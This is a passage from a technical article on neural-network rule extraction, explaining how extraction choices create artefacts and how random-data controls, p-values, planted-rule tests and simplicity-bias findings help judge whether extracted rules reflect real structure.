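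Craven's figures for the same tasks, given in the first section, show identical network accuracies but fidelities up to 3.4 points higher. The identical accuracies suggest that the networks are the same, in which case the difference comes from the extraction.

Query sampling is the main source of artefacts here. Suppose two symptoms each occur in half of all patients and always occur together. Drawing them separately produces a patient with exactly one of them half the time. The training data contained no such patient, so the network's answer is an extrapolation, but Trepan gives it the same weight as any other. The tree may then contain a high-confidence rule about a combination of symptoms that no patient has. The same problem can arise in Kodavanti and colleagues' NeuroRule, also a pedagogical method, when it draws inputs from each feature's range, which doesn't even preserve how common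 each value was.

### Networks built to yield exact rules

Designing the network for rule extraction can avoid approximation. Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables*, build networks from small blocks with at most nine 0/1 inputs each. A block may contain several layers with arbitrary weights, but it has at most 2⁹ = 512 possible input combinations, so their method, TT-rules, writes out the block's truth table and converts it to DNF. A final layer adds up the weighted outputs of the blocks.

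Each block slides along the list of features and applies the same table at every position. In the paper's example, the features are "male", "went to university", "married", "born in the US" and "born in the UK", in that order. A block with four inputs fires only when its first three inputs are 0 and its fourth is 1. At the first position, the rule describes an unmarried woman born in the US who did not go to university. At the second, it describes an unmarried person born in the UK rather than the US who did not go to university.

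Fidelity is 100% by construction at this stage, so no sampling is needed to confirm the match. The rules can still contain artefacts, because even a block with random weights has an exact table. The two rules look alike because they share a table. A block can also only combine features that are close together in the list, so rearranging the columns of a spreadsheet would change which combinations the network could express.

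Two optional steps make the rules shorter. The first ignores impossible combinations, such as being born in two countries, so the rules agree with the network only on inputs considered possible. The second merges rules whose outputs are at least 90% correlated or anti-correlated, which gives up exact agreement. Together, the steps reduced the total size of the rules by 26% on a dataset about income, 55% on one about reoffending and 32% on one about diabetes. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points on the income data and 0.9 points on the diabetes data, and did not fall on the reoffending data.

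Benamira and colleagues tested a large and a small version.

| Dataset | Large: accuracy | Large: rules | Small: accuracy | Small: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas (reoffending) | 68.7% | 42 | 66.4% | 13 |
| Adult (income) | 85.1% | 288 | 84.2% | 130 |
| HELOC (credit) | 73.3% | 807 | 72.7% | 82 |

On a genetic dataset with 23,689 features, the method reached 83.5% accuracy with 9,472 rules, compared with 83.3% for a linear model. Nobody can take in thousands of rules at once, so an exact description of a network may be no easier to understand than the network itself.

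### The choices that can shape the rules

Anyone who repeats an extraction has to know which choices went into it, including those that a software package makes by default.

| Choice | Method where it arises | What it can do to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding activations | Tsukimoto's method, M-of-N | Turn slight differences into logical ones, and hide unequal weights |
| Limiting the length of terms | Tsukimoto's method, Liu and colleagues' experiments | Make an input look necessary when a longer combination could replace it |
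| Clustering and averaging weights | M-of-N | Make inputs look interchangeable |
| Pruning links or inputs | M-of-N, DeepRED | Remove features that matter only in rare cases |
| Refitting after simplification | M-of-N | Correct errors that the network makes |
| Growing and merging trees | DeepRED, ECLAIRE | Bring in irrelevant features and inflate the number of rules |
| Sampling queries | Trepan, NeuroRule | Produce rules about cases that never occur |
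| Setting activation thresholds and naming regions | NeuroLogic | Give a unit a sharper meaning than it has |
| Fixing block size and feature order | TT-rules | Decide in advance which features can appear together |
| Stopping training | Any method | Decide whether the rules are short or long |

Researchers also choose which run to report. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues varied how much data C5.0 needs before it splits a node, and reported only the best-performing rule set for each method and task. Zilke and colleagues planned 36 settings for each network. Such searches make a good result more likely to occur by chance, as Craven's choice among several trees did.

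## How is a random-data control built and run?

Every extraction involves many choices, so the rules alone can't show which of their features come from the data and which come from the procedure. A *random-data control* repeats the whole procedure on *nulls*, which are altered data or networks that lack the structure under test, and compares the results with those from the real data and network. If the nulls yield equally good rules, the real rules are no evidence for that structure.

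*Assessing Data Mining Results via Swap Randomization* (Gionis, Mannila and colleagues, 2006) describes how medical geneticists use the same method. They randomly reassign patients to the "ill" and "healthy" groups, repeat the analysis, and accept a finding only if it is stronger than in, say, 99% of the shuffled datasets. For extracted rules, repeating the analysis includes retraining the network on each shuffled dataset before extracting rules from it.

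### The procedure

1. *State the claim.* Usually this is the learning claim (the rules result from training) or the data claim (the rules hold in new data).
2. *Choose a statistic*, a single number that measures how well the rules support the claim, and decide whether high or low values are better.
3. *Build the null* by removing the structure that the claim is about and keeping as much else as possible.
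4. *Retrain* the network from new initial weights if the null changes the data.
5. *Extract* rules with the same algorithm, settings and tuning as in the real run.
6. *Repeat* steps 3 to 5 many times, with a new random null each time.
7. *Compare* the real value of the statistic with the null values.

The first two steps should come before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a researcher can try several statistics and report the one that happens to separate the real run from the nulls.

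An easy mistake in step 4 is to shuffle the labels but keep the trained network. Trepan uses only the inputs and the network's answers, not the labels, so shuffled labels can affect the rules only through a network trained on them. With the old network, Trepan would return much the same tree as before. Every null run would then look like the real run, and even a genuine rule would fail.

The new network also needs the same stopping criterion as the real one, because Liu and colleagues found that the stopping point can determine whether the rules are short or long. Shuffled labels usually take longer to fit. If the real network trained until its loss was below 0.02 and the null networks trained for the same number of passes through the data, the null networks might stop at a higher loss, which might explain any difference in the rules.

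If a researcher tries 36 extraction settings on the real data and keeps the best result, each null run must also try all 36 and keep its own best, because trying more settings makes a high score more likely by chance. Suppose each setting has a 5% chance of reaching some impressive score on patternless data. If the settings behaved independently, the best of the 36 would reach that score 84% of the time, since 1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 0.84. Real settings give related results, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

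Some runs will crash or time out, as nearly half of DeepRED's did. Leaving out the failed null runs could bias the comparison, because an algorithm may fail most often on a particular kind of network. A cautious analyst assumes that each failed null run would have scored at least as well as the real one.

### Choosing a statistic

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patient records, and half the patients have a disease. Its analysts train a network on 800 records, extract rules, and test the rules on the other 200. Then, 99 times, they shuffle all 1,000 labels, split the records again, and repeat the training and extraction.

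| Statistic | Real run | Null runs, median | Null runs, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on test patients | 96% | 95% | 91–98% |
| Accuracy of the rules on test patients | 84% | 50% | 41–59% |
| Accuracy of the network on training patients | 99% | 98% | 96–100% |
| Number of rules | 14 | 17 | 6–33 |

Fidelity is high in every run because it compares each set of rules with the network they came from. A network that has memorised shuffled labels still classifies every patient, and in this example the extraction algorithm reproduces its classifications well. But the shuffled training records do not help to predict the test patients' labels, so the null rules are right for about half of those patients, while the real rules are right for 84%.

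High fidelity supports the match claim for the null rules as much as for the real ones. Comparing fidelity with chance agreement is enough to test that claim, so no null is needed. Fidelity is a useful statistic in a control when the claim is that training on the real labels made the network easier to describe in rules. If that were true, the real fidelity should be higher than nearly all the null values, and here it isn't.

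Training accuracy also fails as a statistic because a large enough network can fit shuffled labels, and the rules extracted from it may fit them too. Accuracy on held-out records is usually the best choice for the data claim. If one label is much more common than the other, though, a rule that always predicts the common label scores well in both real and null runs, so Cohen's kappa between the rules' predictions and the true labels is better.

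A short rule set can look like a discovery, but a high count can also suggest structure. For example, Gionis and colleagues suggest counting the feature combinations that occur more often than some threshold, where a larger number suggests more structure. Anyone who uses the number of rules as a statistic must decide in advance whether a low or high count supports the claim, and neither is reliable evidence.

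If a control scored rules by brevity, a null run that returned the single rule "always no" would beat any real discovery. Genuine rules can also be long. The XOR function of eight inputs, which DeepRED extracted, needs 1,024 conditions in DNF, more than any other function of eight inputs except its negation. If we shuffled the 256 labels in its truth table, the shortest exact rules for the result would almost certainly be shorter than the real ones, and the control would rank the real ones lower.

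If having more rules counts as a better result, a network that has memorised noise can score well, because an algorithm may need many rules to describe it. Comparing sizes also fails when trees reach a size limit. Trepan stops at 15 internal nodes, so if both the real and the null trees reach this limit, their sizes are equal whatever the networks have learned. Fixing the number of rules and comparing accuracy is more informative, as is plotting accuracy against the number of rules for the real and null runs.

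### What each null keeps and destroys

| Null | Keeps | Destroys | Retrain? | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The inputs and the share of each label | Any link between inputs and labels | Yes | Data claim |
| Random inputs | The labels and, if wanted, how common each feature is | Links between features, and between features and labels | Yes | Data claim, but less cleanly |
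| Features permuted within a class | The labels and how common each feature is in each class | How features combine within a class | Yes | Data claim for combinations of features |
| Swap randomisation | The number of 1s in every row and column | All other structure, including links to the labels | Yes | Data claim beyond what the totals explain |
| Knockoff features | All the original data, with artificial features added | Nothing in the originals; the added features have no link to the label of their own | Yes, with the added features | Data claim for single features |
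| Untrained network | The inputs, the architecture and the way of choosing initial weights | Everything that training added | No | Learning claim |
| Partly reinitialised network | The trained weights outside the chosen layers | What training added to the chosen layers | No | Learning claim for those layers |

A random-data control usually starts with shuffling the labels, which leaves the patients' inputs unchanged. Random inputs change more than is needed to test the data claim. They can include patients who never occur in reality, as Trepan's queries can, but here the network must also fit those patients. The null rules may differ from the real ones for this reason alone.

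Any link between inputs and labels is enough to pass a shuffled-label control, which limits what the control can show. Suppose the extracted rule is "(A and B) or (not C)", but only C is related to the disease. The rule may still be more accurate than every null, although "A and B" contributes nothing. In *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, Ojala and Garriga (2010) pair the shuffled-label test with a second one that checks whether a classifier uses dependencies between features. The second test shuffles the values of each feature separately among the records of one class, then does the same for the other class.

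The table below shows this procedure and a swap applied to four invented patients. Each group of four digits gives the values of features A, B, C and D, and bold marks the changes.

| Patient | Label | Original | After one swap | After permuting A within each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ill | 1 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 0 | **0** 0 1 0 |
| 2 | Ill | 0 1 1 1 | **1** 1 **0** 1 | **1** 1 1 1 |
| 3 | Well | 1 1 0 0 | **0** 1 **1** 0 | **0** 1 0 0 |
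| 4 | Well | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 | **1** 0 0 1 |

The rules "ill if C" and "ill if exactly one of A and B" both fit the original patients perfectly. In the last column, the two ill patients have exchanged their values of A, and so have the two well patients. One patient in each class still has A, but the rule about A and B is now wrong for all four patients. The rule "ill if C" is still right for all four, because every ill patient has C and no well patient does, and exchanging values within a class can't change that. A full null would also permute B, C and D. On a large dataset with the same pattern, permuting within classes would reduce the accuracy of the rule about A and B to about 50%.

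The rule "ill if C" would fail this control, because the null runs would find the same rule with the same accuracy. The failure would show only that the rule doesn't depend on a combination of features, and those who proposed it didn't claim that it does.

### Swap randomisation

Some patients have many more recorded symptoms than others, perhaps because they are sicker or had more tests. This makes any two symptoms tend to occur together, so a rule with the condition "A and B" may just pick out patients with long records. A control built by swap randomisation tests for this by keeping the number of 1s in each patient's row as well as in each symptom's column.

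To make a swap, we look for two rows and two columns where one row has a 1 and then a 0, and the other has a 0 and then a 1. We exchange the 1s and 0s in those four cells. In the small table, patient 2 has C but not A, and patient 3 has A but not C. After the swap, patient 2 has A but not C, and patient 3 has C but not A. Patient 2 still has three features and patient 3 still has two, and each feature still occurs in two patients. This swap makes both rules wrong for patients 2 and 3.

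Building a null table takes a long series of random swaps. Gionis and colleagues report an estimate that the number of steps need only be of the same order as the number of 1s in the table. Counting only valid swaps as steps favours tables from which many swaps are possible, so the possible tables aren't sampled equally. Counting failed attempts as steps too corrects this.

Gionis and colleagues use two artificial tables to show why row totals matter. Each table has 120 rows and nine columns, and the columns for features X and Y are identical in both. X and Y occur together in 60 rows. Those rows are otherwise ordinary in one table but almost all 1s in the other. They generated 1,000 random tables with the same totals as each original.

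| | Both features, real table | Random tables, average | Random tables, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rows | 60 | 52.4 | 59 |
| Rows full of 1s | 60 | 63.2 | 69 |

In the table with ordinary rows, X and Y occur together more often than in any of the random tables. In the other table, they occur together slightly less often than expected from the totals. A test that used only the X and Y columns would give the same result for both tables.

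Swaps need two adjustments before they are used on a network's training data. First, values should be swapped only between patients of the same class. If values move between ill and well patients while the labels stay in place, the swaps also destroy the link to the labels, so a rule might pass because of a single strong feature. Swapping within a class preserves how common each feature is in each class, as Ojala and Garriga's permutation does, and also preserves the row totals. Second, where a category is coded as several 0/1 columns, swaps should move the whole category rather than single digits. Otherwise, a swap in the mushroom data, for instance, could produce a mushroom with two odours and no cap colour.

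### Holding a known result fixed

Hanhijärvi, Ojala and colleagues (2009), in *Tell Me Something I Don't Know*, raise the related problem that when analysts apply several methods to the same data, one result may only reflect another. Rules extracted from a network often have this problem, because a simpler method may already have found most of the pattern. In Liu and colleagues' mushroom experiment, C4.5 found without a network that odour nearly determines whether a mushroom is edible, and the network's rule added a condition about the spore print. Shuffling all the labels would not test this added condition, because the odour condition alone would outperform rules extracted from the shuffled data.

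A better control shuffles the edibility labels only among mushrooms with the same odour. This preserves the exact link between odour and edibility but removes any link between spore print and edibility within an odour group. If the rule extracted from the real data is more accurate than the rules extracted from the shuffled data, the network has learned something that odour doesn't explain.

Knockoff features are another way to test individual features. A *knockoff* is an artificial partner for a real feature, generated without using the labels. Swapping any real feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the features unchanged, so the knockoffs have the same correlations as the originals. We train one network on the real features and knockoffs together and extract rules from it. If the rules use knockoffs about as often as real features, a feature's appearance in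 a rule is weak evidence that it matters. This method takes fewer training runs than shuffling the labels 99 times, but it doubles the number of inputs and requires a good model of how the features vary together.

### Nulls made from networks

An untrained network takes much less compute to produce than a retrained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper in favor of statistical tests of explanations, lists several nulls of this kind that take no more compute than a single pass through the network. To test the learning claim, we extract rules from many copies of the architecture with random initial weights and compare these rules with those from the trained network.

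A control network's initial weights should come from the same source as the trained network's. Towell and Shavlik's networks began with weights that encoded an expert's rules. If they were compared with fully random networks, the extracted rules might be credited to training even when they only reproduced the expert's rules. The right null is the initial network with the expert's weights still in place.

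Reinitialising part of a network serves the same purpose for a claim about particular layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests whether a small language model, Pythia-160m, represents the location of places. A linear model could already predict latitude and longitude moderately well (R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect) from Pythia's embeddings, the vectors that stand for words before any further processing. The null therefore kept the embeddings and randomised only the later layers, so that information already in the embeddings would not be attributed to those layers. For an extraction method such as DeepRED, one could likewise randomise the last hidden layers and keep the first, to find out whether the rules depend on what the last layers learned.

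A copy of the network saved partway through training can also serve as a null. It tests the narrower claim that the rules result from the later part of training.

### The p-value

The comparison in step 7 usually takes the form of a p-value:

p = (1 + number of null runs at least as good as the real run) / (number of null runs + 1)

Suppose the hospital's rules had been right on 57.5% of the test patients instead of 84%. Two of the 99 null runs would then have done at least as well, so p would be (1 + 2) / (99 + 1) = 0.03.

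The formula adds 1 because the real run counts as one of the runs. If the labels have no connection with the inputs, the real labels are one more random ordering, so the real run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The probability that it finishes in the top three is therefore 3 in 100, or less if ties count against it. Without the added 1s, the formula would give p = 0 whenever the real run came first, even though that would happen one time in 20 with 19 null runs and no real pattern.

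Because 1 is added to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value, the probability of obtaining 0.05 or below when there is nothing to find is at most 5%, however many null runs there are. The smallest possible p-value is 1 / (number of null runs + 1), which is 0.05 for 19 runs, 0.01 for 99 and 0.001 for 999. Nineteen runs are enough to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, which helps when each run takes hours, but the real run must then beat all of them.

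A p-value of 0.03 means that the same procedure applied to patternless data would rank this high about three times in a hundred. It is not the probability that the rules are false. The value is also imprecise. If about 3% of all possible null runs would match the real one, another batch of 99 might easily contain one such run or five, giving p-values of 0.02 or 0.06. Running more nulls helps when a result is close to the threshold, but the number should be fixed in advance, because adding runs until p falls below 0.05 makes a false positive more likely.

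The p-value also depends on the direction of the comparison. In the artificial table with ordinary rows, X and Y occurred together more often than in any of the 1,000 random tables, so p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001. For the table with rows full of 1s, Gionis and colleagues report p = 0.07. Their formula uses whichever end of the ranking is closer to the real value, which here is the lower end, because only 70 random tables had 60 or fewer joint occurrences. To test whether X and Y occur together unusually often, the upper end is the relevant one, and there p is at least 0.93. Choosing the closer end after seeing the result also doubles the chance of a false alarm, so a test in both directions should double the p-value.

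Once the real run beats every null run, the p-value is the same whether the margin is narrow or huge. Gionis and colleagues also use a Z score, the distance between the real value and the null average in standard deviations. For the table with ordinary rows, this is (60 − 52.4) / 2.5 ≈ 3. In the hospital example, rules with 84% accuracy would be almost ten standard deviations above the null average, because the standard deviation of chance accuracy on 200 patients is only about 3.5 points. The p-value and the Z score are both worth reporting, along with the difference in percentage points, which is what a doctor would care about.

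The procedure so far tests the rule set as a whole. If someone tests 40 rules separately at the 0.05 threshold, two will pass on average even in patternless data. To prevent this, we can record the score of the best single rule in each null run and compare every rule from the real data with those scores. A rule then passes only if it beats the best rule from about 95% of the null runs, which keeps the chance of accepting even one false rule at about 5%.

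### Planted-rule tests

The p-value limits how often a control passes rules that reflect nothing, but not how often it fails genuine rules. An extraction algorithm that always returned "always no" would never pass a control by mistake, but it would also never find anything. A *planted-rule test* generates data from a known rule and runs the whole procedure on it to check whether the procedure recovers that rule.

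The planted data should resemble the real data in size, number of features and noise. To imitate the hospital, we could keep the 1,000 patients' features, label them with a rule such as "(A and B) or (not C)", and flip 15% of the labels at random. We then train, extract, run the nulls, and note whether p is at most 0.05. If this happens in 45 of 50 planted datasets, a failed control on the real data is good evidence against a rule of that strength. If it happens in only 10 of 50, a failed control means very little. (These numbers are invented.)

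The test has to include training, because a hand-built network can make rules easier to extract. In Zilke and colleagues' XOR experiment, DeepRED extracted perfect rules from a hand-built network that combined the eight inputs in pairs, then combined the pairs, and so on. DeepRED therefore needed to see only each combination of values within a pair, not each combination of all eight inputs, and it produced sensible rules from as few as 29% of the possible inputs. For an XOR of four inputs, the examples 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 are enough in the best case, because they contain all four combinations of the first two inputs and of the last two.

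González (2017), in *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks*, a bachelor's thesis from the same research group, tried to repeat this success with trained networks. Their layers were the same sizes as the hand-built network's, but each unit received input from every unit in the previous layer. In preliminary experiments, DeepRED did not succeed on these networks, even when they had been trained on all 256 inputs. When DeepRED was given only some of the inputs, its rules were right on at most half of the rest. The success with the hand-built network shows that DeepRED can recover XOR from a network that computes it in neat steps, but not that training produces such a network.

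González's main experiments are a fuller planted-rule test. She generated 19 random Boolean formulas with 6 to 14 inputs and added the eight-input XOR function. For each function, she trained a network with three hidden layers on the complete truth table until it made no errors. She then extracted rules with methods that built on DeepRED, some of which first removed unnecessary connections from the network or pushed its activations towards their extremes.

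With the complete truth table available for extraction and no limit on the thresholds for each unit, the methods recovered almost all the functions with at least 95% accuracy. The networks were perfect, so the rules' fidelity to them equalled their accuracy. The result is encouraging but easier to achieve than it looks, because always giving a function's most common answer would be over 80% accurate on more than half of the 20 functions. The truth tables also contained no irrelevant inputs, which González left out so that methods that prune connections would not have an unfair advantage. The test therefore could not show whether an algorithm puts irrelevant features into its rules, as DeepRED did in Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' experiments. Liu and colleagues' planted-rule test was stricter in this respect because it included ten variables of pure noise.

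When the methods had only part of the truth table for extraction, González compared them with C4.5, which learned from the same examples without a network. No method was significantly better than C4.5 without first pruning the network's connections. With pruning and 25% of the truth table, one method beat C4.5 on 16 of the 20 functions. But pruning changes the network, and González allowed it to reduce accuracy by up to 1%. If the real network is pruned before extraction, every null network needs to be pruned too.

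XOR was again the exception. Even with the complete truth table, the best accuracy was 90.2%, after pruning, and several other runs exceeded the 24-hour time limit. When the algorithm received only part of the truth table, the rules became less accurate on the remaining inputs as it received more examples. C4.5 had the same problem, which González explains with a two-input example. If a tree learner sees that 00 gives 0 while 01 and 10 both give 1, it will predict that 11 also gives 1, but the correct output is 0. Changing any single input reverses the output of XOR, so the most similar examples are always misleading.

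To find out whether networks have the same weakness, González trained new ones on parts of the XOR truth table and tested them on the rest.

| Share of the truth table used for training | Network accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44.3% |
| 25% | 42.6% |
| 50% | 45.9% |
| 75% | 69.4% |
| 90% | 92.3% |

Networks trained on up to half of the truth table had not learned XOR, so no extraction algorithm could have recovered it from them. Those trained on 90% had largely learned it, but DeepRED's difficulties with networks that computed XOR perfectly suggest that extraction would still have failed. A planted-rule test should therefore report the accuracy of both the network and the rules. If both are poor, the remedy is more data or better training. If only the rules are poor, the extraction algorithm is missing something the network has learned, and a failed control on real data could have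 the same cause.

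## Why can a network with nothing to learn still yield neat rules?

A procedure that recovers planted rules can also return tidy rules when the data contain no rule. The causes are what networks compute before any training, the search for rules that fit, and the pruning that follows.

### What a single unit can compute

There are 2⁴ = 16 Boolean functions of two 0/1 inputs, A and B, and a single threshold unit can compute 14 of them. The exceptions are XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and its negation.

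A unit with bias b and weights u for A and v for B cannot compute XOR. It would have to fire for A alone and for B alone, so b + u and b + v would both have to be above zero, and so would their sum, 2b + u + v. It would also have to stay off when neither input is present and when both are, so neither b nor b + u + v could be above zero, and neither could their sum. But that sum is also 2b + u + v, so the conditions contradict each other. The negation of XOR fails in the same way.

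The table groups the 16 functions by kind and gives the calculated share of random units that compute each kind when the weights and bias are drawn from the same normal distribution with mean zero.

| Functions | Number | Share of random units |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0, always 1 | 2 | 55% |
| A, not A, B, not B | 4 | 19% |
| AND of two conditions, such as "A and not B" | 4 | 13% |
| OR of two conditions, such as "A or B" | 4 | 13% |
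| XOR and its negation | 2 | 0% |

Any rule extracted from such a unit can therefore only be a familiar logic gate or something simpler. If A is fever and B is a cough, random weights may well give the rule "fever without a cough", which sounds like a clinical finding.

The share of possible functions that a single unit can compute shrinks quickly as inputs are added, to 104 of 256 for three inputs and 1,882 of 65,536 for four. The functions it can compute are also unusually orderly. If A has a positive weight, its presence can only raise the sum, so A never appears negated in the unit's shortest DNF. Every single-unit network has this kind of consistency, trained or not, though a doctor might be reassured to see that fever only ever counts towards a diagnosis.

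### What networks with random weights compute

Hidden layers remove the restriction. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) shows that one hidden layer of 2ⁿ⁻¹ ReLU units is enough to compute every Boolean function of n inputs. A ReLU unit outputs its sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For seven inputs, the layer needs 64 units. One might expect random weights in such a network to produce a random function, with no short formula.

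Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested this on a network with seven 0/1 inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs each and one output. They checked that the network could compute almost any function of its inputs. Then they drew up to 10¹⁰ random sets of weights and counted how often the network computed each function.

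Seven binary inputs give a truth table with 128 rows, so there are 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions. Some functions turned up many times in 10¹⁰ draws, although the chance of any repeat would be less than one in 10¹⁸ if all functions were equally likely. The function ranked r by frequency had a probability close to 1/(89r), so the hundredth most common function appeared in about one network in 8,900.

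To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's output column as a string of 128 digits and counted the "words" that a Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm needs to build it, where each new word extends an earlier stretch of the string. They averaged the counts for the string read forwards and backwards, then multiplied by log₂ 128 = 7. For example, a function that copies the last input has the column 0101…, which takes three words (0, then 1, then a repetition of the pattern to the end), so its complexity is 7 × 3 = 21.

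All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues fit this with an upper limit from information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the complexity of function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the limit by the same factor. The theory doesn't prove that networks favour some functions over others. It implies that if they do, the favoured ones must be simple.

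A function can be compressible without having a short rule. XOR, for example, has a very regular output column but a long DNF. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore also reduced each function to a small DNF with a standard algorithm and counted its operations. Probability fell as this count rose, too. This result matters more for rule extraction because it means that networks with random weights tend to compute functions with short rules. An extraction algorithm that describes an untrained network perfectly will therefore often return a short rule.

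### Why random weights favour simple functions

Mingard and colleagues proved part of the explanation for a single threshold unit with no bias. A unit with two inputs, A and B, never fires when neither is present, because the weighted sum is then zero. If A's weight is larger in size than B's, the signs of the two weights determine whether the unit fires in the other three cases.

| Sign of A's weight | Sign of B's weight | Rows with output 1 | Function |
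|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 3 | A or B |
| + | − | 2 | A |
| − | + | 1 | B and not A |
| − | − | 0 | Always 0 |

The four sign patterns are equally likely, so the unit is equally likely to output 1 on zero, one, two or three rows. The theorem extends this to n inputs. If the weight distribution is symmetric around zero, every number of 1s from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has probability 2⁻ⁿ.

With seven binary inputs, the unit outputs 0 everywhere with probability 1/128, whereas a function picked uniformly from all 2¹²⁸ would do so with probability 1/2¹²⁸. About one random unit in five gives the same answer on more than 90% of the 128 input combinations, because 25 of the 128 equally likely counts of 1s are that extreme. Such lopsided functions have short descriptions, and rules can agree with them on many input combinations by chance.

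Among the units that output 1 on exactly half the rows, the seven most likely functions each copy one input. If any of these were extracted from a network trained on patient records, it would read as the simple diagnostic rule "ill if this symptom is present".

Adding ReLU layers strengthens an untrained network's bias toward functions that give the same output for most inputs. Mingard and colleagues proved this for very wide networks and found that, as layers are added, the probabilities of "always 0" and "always 1" each approach one half. So the rules extracted from a very deep untrained network may be shorter than those extracted from the same network after training.

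Input coding can also matter. If a single unit with no bias receives −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, flipping the sign of every input also flips the sign of their weighted sum, so the unit always outputs 1 on exactly half of the rows. This exception largely disappears in networks with several hidden layers.

### How general is this preference?

The main objection is that only some network designs have this preference for simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave random weights to networks with various activation functions, the fixed functions that units apply to the weighted sums of their inputs. They measured the complexity of each resulting function by its frequencies, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compressed. Nearly all the ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights.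 Networks with tanh units (S-shaped, like the sigmoid) or sine units computed much more complex functions as their weights or depth increased.

Even so, ReLUs are very common, and residual connections and layer normalisation, two other popular components, also limited complexity. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. Its random functions looked like white noise, and it was practically useless for learning.

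In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) varied the initial weights of tanh networks to find out how the preference for simplicity affects training. They again used seven-input functions, in networks with ten layers of 40 units, and set the standard deviation of the initial weights to values from 1 to 8. At 1, the preference was about as strong as in a ReLU network. At 8 it was weaker, though the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function. Complex functions were nevertheless more likely in total, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra unit of complexity.

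They then trained both kinds of network without error on 64 of the 128 rows and examined their answers on the other 64. In three target functions that they studied closely, the network with small initial weights most often settled on a function simpler than the target, while the one with large initial weights typically settled on a more complex one. Rules that describe each network exactly could therefore be too short for the first and too long for the second, so changing the initial weights may change the length of the rules even when the data stay the same.

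Researchers disagree about how much of a trained network's behaviour comes from this initial preference and how much from gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that two training methods produced particular functions about as often as random sampling of weights that fit the data, although the match was much worse under different assumptions about the weights. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews two later experiments that seem to conflict. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted a training set of up to 32 examples, and found that these networks did worse on new data than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used larger training sets, and in many of their models the typical network that fitted the data did at least as well as a trained one.

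Pakman and colleagues suggest that the amount of data explains the conflict. They considered networks with weights of −1 or 1 that fit 30, 300 or 600 training images, and estimated how well a typical one classifies new images. The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the number of training images grew. They used small networks and pictures of digits and clothing, so the finding may not carry over to the tables of patients or voters from which people usually extract rules. But it does mean that a rule from a network trained on a few dozen records could be short because of gradient descent as well as the architecture.

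A preference for simple functions may also be wrong for such tables. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, designed activation functions for particular tasks and found that functions favouring greater complexity worked better than ReLUs on some tabular data. On image tasks, the best functions were almost identical to ReLUs. If the real pattern in a table is complicated, a ReLU network may miss part of it and yield a rule that is neater than the pattern itself.

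### Choosing the luckiest rules

Selection is another source of neat rules when a network is trained on meaningless labels. Suppose we record ten yes/no symptoms for each of 64 patients and toss a coin to decide whether each patient counts as ill. We then look for AND-rules with three conditions, such as "fever and no cough and a rash", that predict "ill" without error.

There are 120 ways to choose three symptoms from ten, and a rule can require each symptom to be present or absent, so there are 120 × 2³ = 960 possible rules. Each rule has three yes/no conditions, so it covers about one patient in eight, or 8 of the 64. The chance that coin tosses labelled all eight "ill" is 1/2⁸ = 1/256, so we should expect 960/256 = 3.75 perfect rules. On new patients, whose labels come from new coin tosses, each of these rules will be right half the time.

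The same calculation for rules of other lengths shows how quickly luck takes over.

| Conditions in the rule | Possible rules | Patients covered by each | Perfect rules expected by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 32 | 0.000000005 |
| 2 | 180 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 960 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 3,360 | 4 | 210 |
| 5 | 8,064 | 2 | 2,016 |

A perfect two-condition rule would be impressive here, since chance would produce one only about three times in a thousand, but a perfect four-condition rule is worthless as evidence. The table also understates how many perfect rules chance produces, because it assumes that every rule covers the same number of patients. If symptoms occur at random, some three-condition rules cover only three or four patients and easily fit them all by chance, so the expected number of perfect three-condition rules rises from 3.75 to about 15.

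*Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms* (Jensen and Cohen, 2000) traces three faults of learning algorithms to this kind of selection: choosing the wrong feature for a split, overfitting, and searching so widely that the results get worse. In each case, the algorithm scores many candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one. The best of many scores is partly luck, so judging it as if it were the only score makes it look better than it is. Any one of the 960 rules has only a 0.4% chance of being perfect, so a perfect rule seems highly significant on its own, but about four of the 960 should be perfect by chance.

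One remedy is the Bonferroni adjustment, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 960 rules, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.00005, and a perfect rule must cover at least 15 patients to pass. With 100 symptoms there would be about 1.3 million three-condition rules, but 25 patients would be enough, because each additional patient halves the chance of a perfect fit. Jensen (1997) found in *Adjusting for Multiple Testing in Decision Tree Pruning* that pruning trees with this adjustment led to better models, and took that as evidence that multiple testing is an important cause of overfitting.

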